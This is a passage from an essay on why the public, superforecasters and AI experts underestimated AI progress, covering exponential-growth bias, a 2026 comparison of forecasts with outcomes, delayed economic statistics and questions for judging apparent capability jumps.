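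Later evidence suggests that explanations can help. In 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to think of coronavirus infections as growing in a straight line. People taught to avoid this mistake gave better estimates and became more supportive of social distancing. The task was easier than Wagenaar and Sagaria's because it concerned a few days of growth, and the instructions addressed the specific error.

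These experiments used simple series of numbers, while most people learn about AI progress from news stories and from trying chatbots themselves. The bias is probably at least as strong for them, because they have no series to extend. Someone who expects next year's improvement to equal last year's will be a little wrong after one doubling and very wrong after four. This error can shock people even when the growth rate is constant, so their shock is not evidence that the rate has risen.

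### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasters have also been surprised by how fast AI has progressed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

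| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, Todd's own forecast | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's own forecast | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
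| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

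Todd identifies two mistakes in his own forecasting. First, he read test scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20. This happens because the scores are bounded, and it makes steady progress surprising. Second, he underestimated a real acceleration. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress stayed on the faster trend. He corrected both mistakes in late 2025 and found that his forecasts became more accurate.

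Some forecasts were accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. They had an advantage on FrontierMath because OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24 per cent and they were forecasting only one year ahead.

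Some forecasters expected faster change than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to 75 per cent. Todd also expected more revenue by the end of 2026 than now seems likely. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

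Overconfidence makes the surprises worse. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers questions about future AI and had them give ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answers. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. Expertise doesn't protect much against this kind of error. Cotra published predictions for 2026 in January, and with ten months of the year left, she found that her software forecasts had been much too conservative.

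### Official statistics arrive late

Unlike test scores, economic statistics cover the whole economy but show changes slowly. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends and then revises it repeatedly. Any acceleration that began in early January would first appear in late April, averaged over the whole quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its detailed occupational figures on three years of surveys. In a simple three-year average, a 30 per cent fall in the latest year would appear as a 10 per cent fall.

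For an effect that grows exponentially, the latest published figure shows this fraction of its current size:

2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

Statistics that are a year out of date show half the current size of an effect that doubles every year, and a quarter of the current size of one that doubles every six months. The faster AI's effects grow, the more statistics with the same delay understate them.

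Noise in productivity data adds to the delay. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth this year and its contribution doubles annually. If economists cannot distinguish less than one point from ordinary fluctuations, the effect would first be detectable four years from now, when it reaches 1.6 points. If the figures for that year take another year to arrive, the contribution will have reached 3.2 points by the time economists see them. The change would look sudden to the public even though the contribution had been doubling steadily for five years.

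Late statistics can therefore hide a real acceleration and also make steady exponential growth look abrupt. But the delay is not evidence that AI already has a large hidden effect. The near absence of measurable effects in 2026 fits just as well with AI having had little economic effect so far, which is plausible because people spend few hours using it.

### Whether frequent releases keep the public informed

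There are good reasons to doubt that the change would surprise the public much. More than a billion people use AI every week, and companies release new models every few months. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. If internal progress runs at 28 ECI points a year and a company releases its best model every two months, each release would score fewer than 5 points above the last. Competition also discourages companies from holding back a model that would win customers.

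Companies have also published a good deal about the acceleration itself. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, so Mowshowitz was surprised that the report surprised so many people. On this view, people who were paying attention had enough information to see what was coming.

But even attentive, well-informed specialists made mistakes. Greenblatt, who studies this question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. Frequent releases may not correct the underlying bias either. In a 1978 experiment by Wagenaar and Han Timmers, people did not extend exponential series more accurately when they saw more data points.

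ChatGPT's arrival shows how hard it is to say whether a change surprised people. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the technology of the time with a survey of 352 AI experts from six years earlier and judged that, across 32 milestones, the experts had got the pace "just right". But the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both can be true because errors on individual milestones can cancel out in an average, so an expert could be right about the general pace and still be astonished that language models could write essays and computer code.

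When companies release models often, people who use AI every week know roughly what it can do and are unlikely to be surprised by a technology they have never seen. They learn much less about how quickly the pace is changing, especially if they use free or older models. This protection from surprise also depends on companies continuing to release their best work. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, and if that pause lasts, people will not learn what its unreleased models can do by using its older ones, however widely those are used.

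### Questions that separate a real jump from an apparent one

When a new model seems to come from nowhere, a forecaster can ask:

1. **When did the company's own staff first use it?** The date of internal access gives the true pace. If a company releases three generations at once, it has made three steps and published them together.
2. **Does the jump also appear on an open-ended scale?** Astra's near-perfect mathematics score came with a rise of only 4 ECI points over its predecessor. An open-ended scale is not a perfect check, since Fithian found that time horizons themselves rise too easily between 2 and 30 minutes.
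3. **Did the testers change anything?** A new version of the test, a different setup or a larger budget for each answer can all raise the score of an unchanged model.
4. **Did partial results improve beforehand?** If errors per step had been falling steadily for a year, the agent has crossed a reliability threshold. If they fell suddenly as well, the jump is more likely to be real.
5. **Did the capability change, or the price and access?** A feature that becomes free can change millions of people's habits without any progress in research.
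6. **Did the company spend unusually much on this model?** Anthropic's Mythos seemed to make six months of progress in two on the company's own index, while outside estimates put it on trend on the public one. The outsiders had derived their estimates from Anthropic's scores, so the two readings were not independent. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model, and thought that a one-off increase in training compute or simple catching-up was the likeliest explanation.
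7. **Do the next models stay on the steeper line?** Anthropic's later internal models did, which counts against Todd's reading of Mythos.
8. **Does performance on real work rise too?** Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's models could reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than test scores implied. A jump that appears in tests but not in such records may matter less than it seems, at least until people learn to use the new model.
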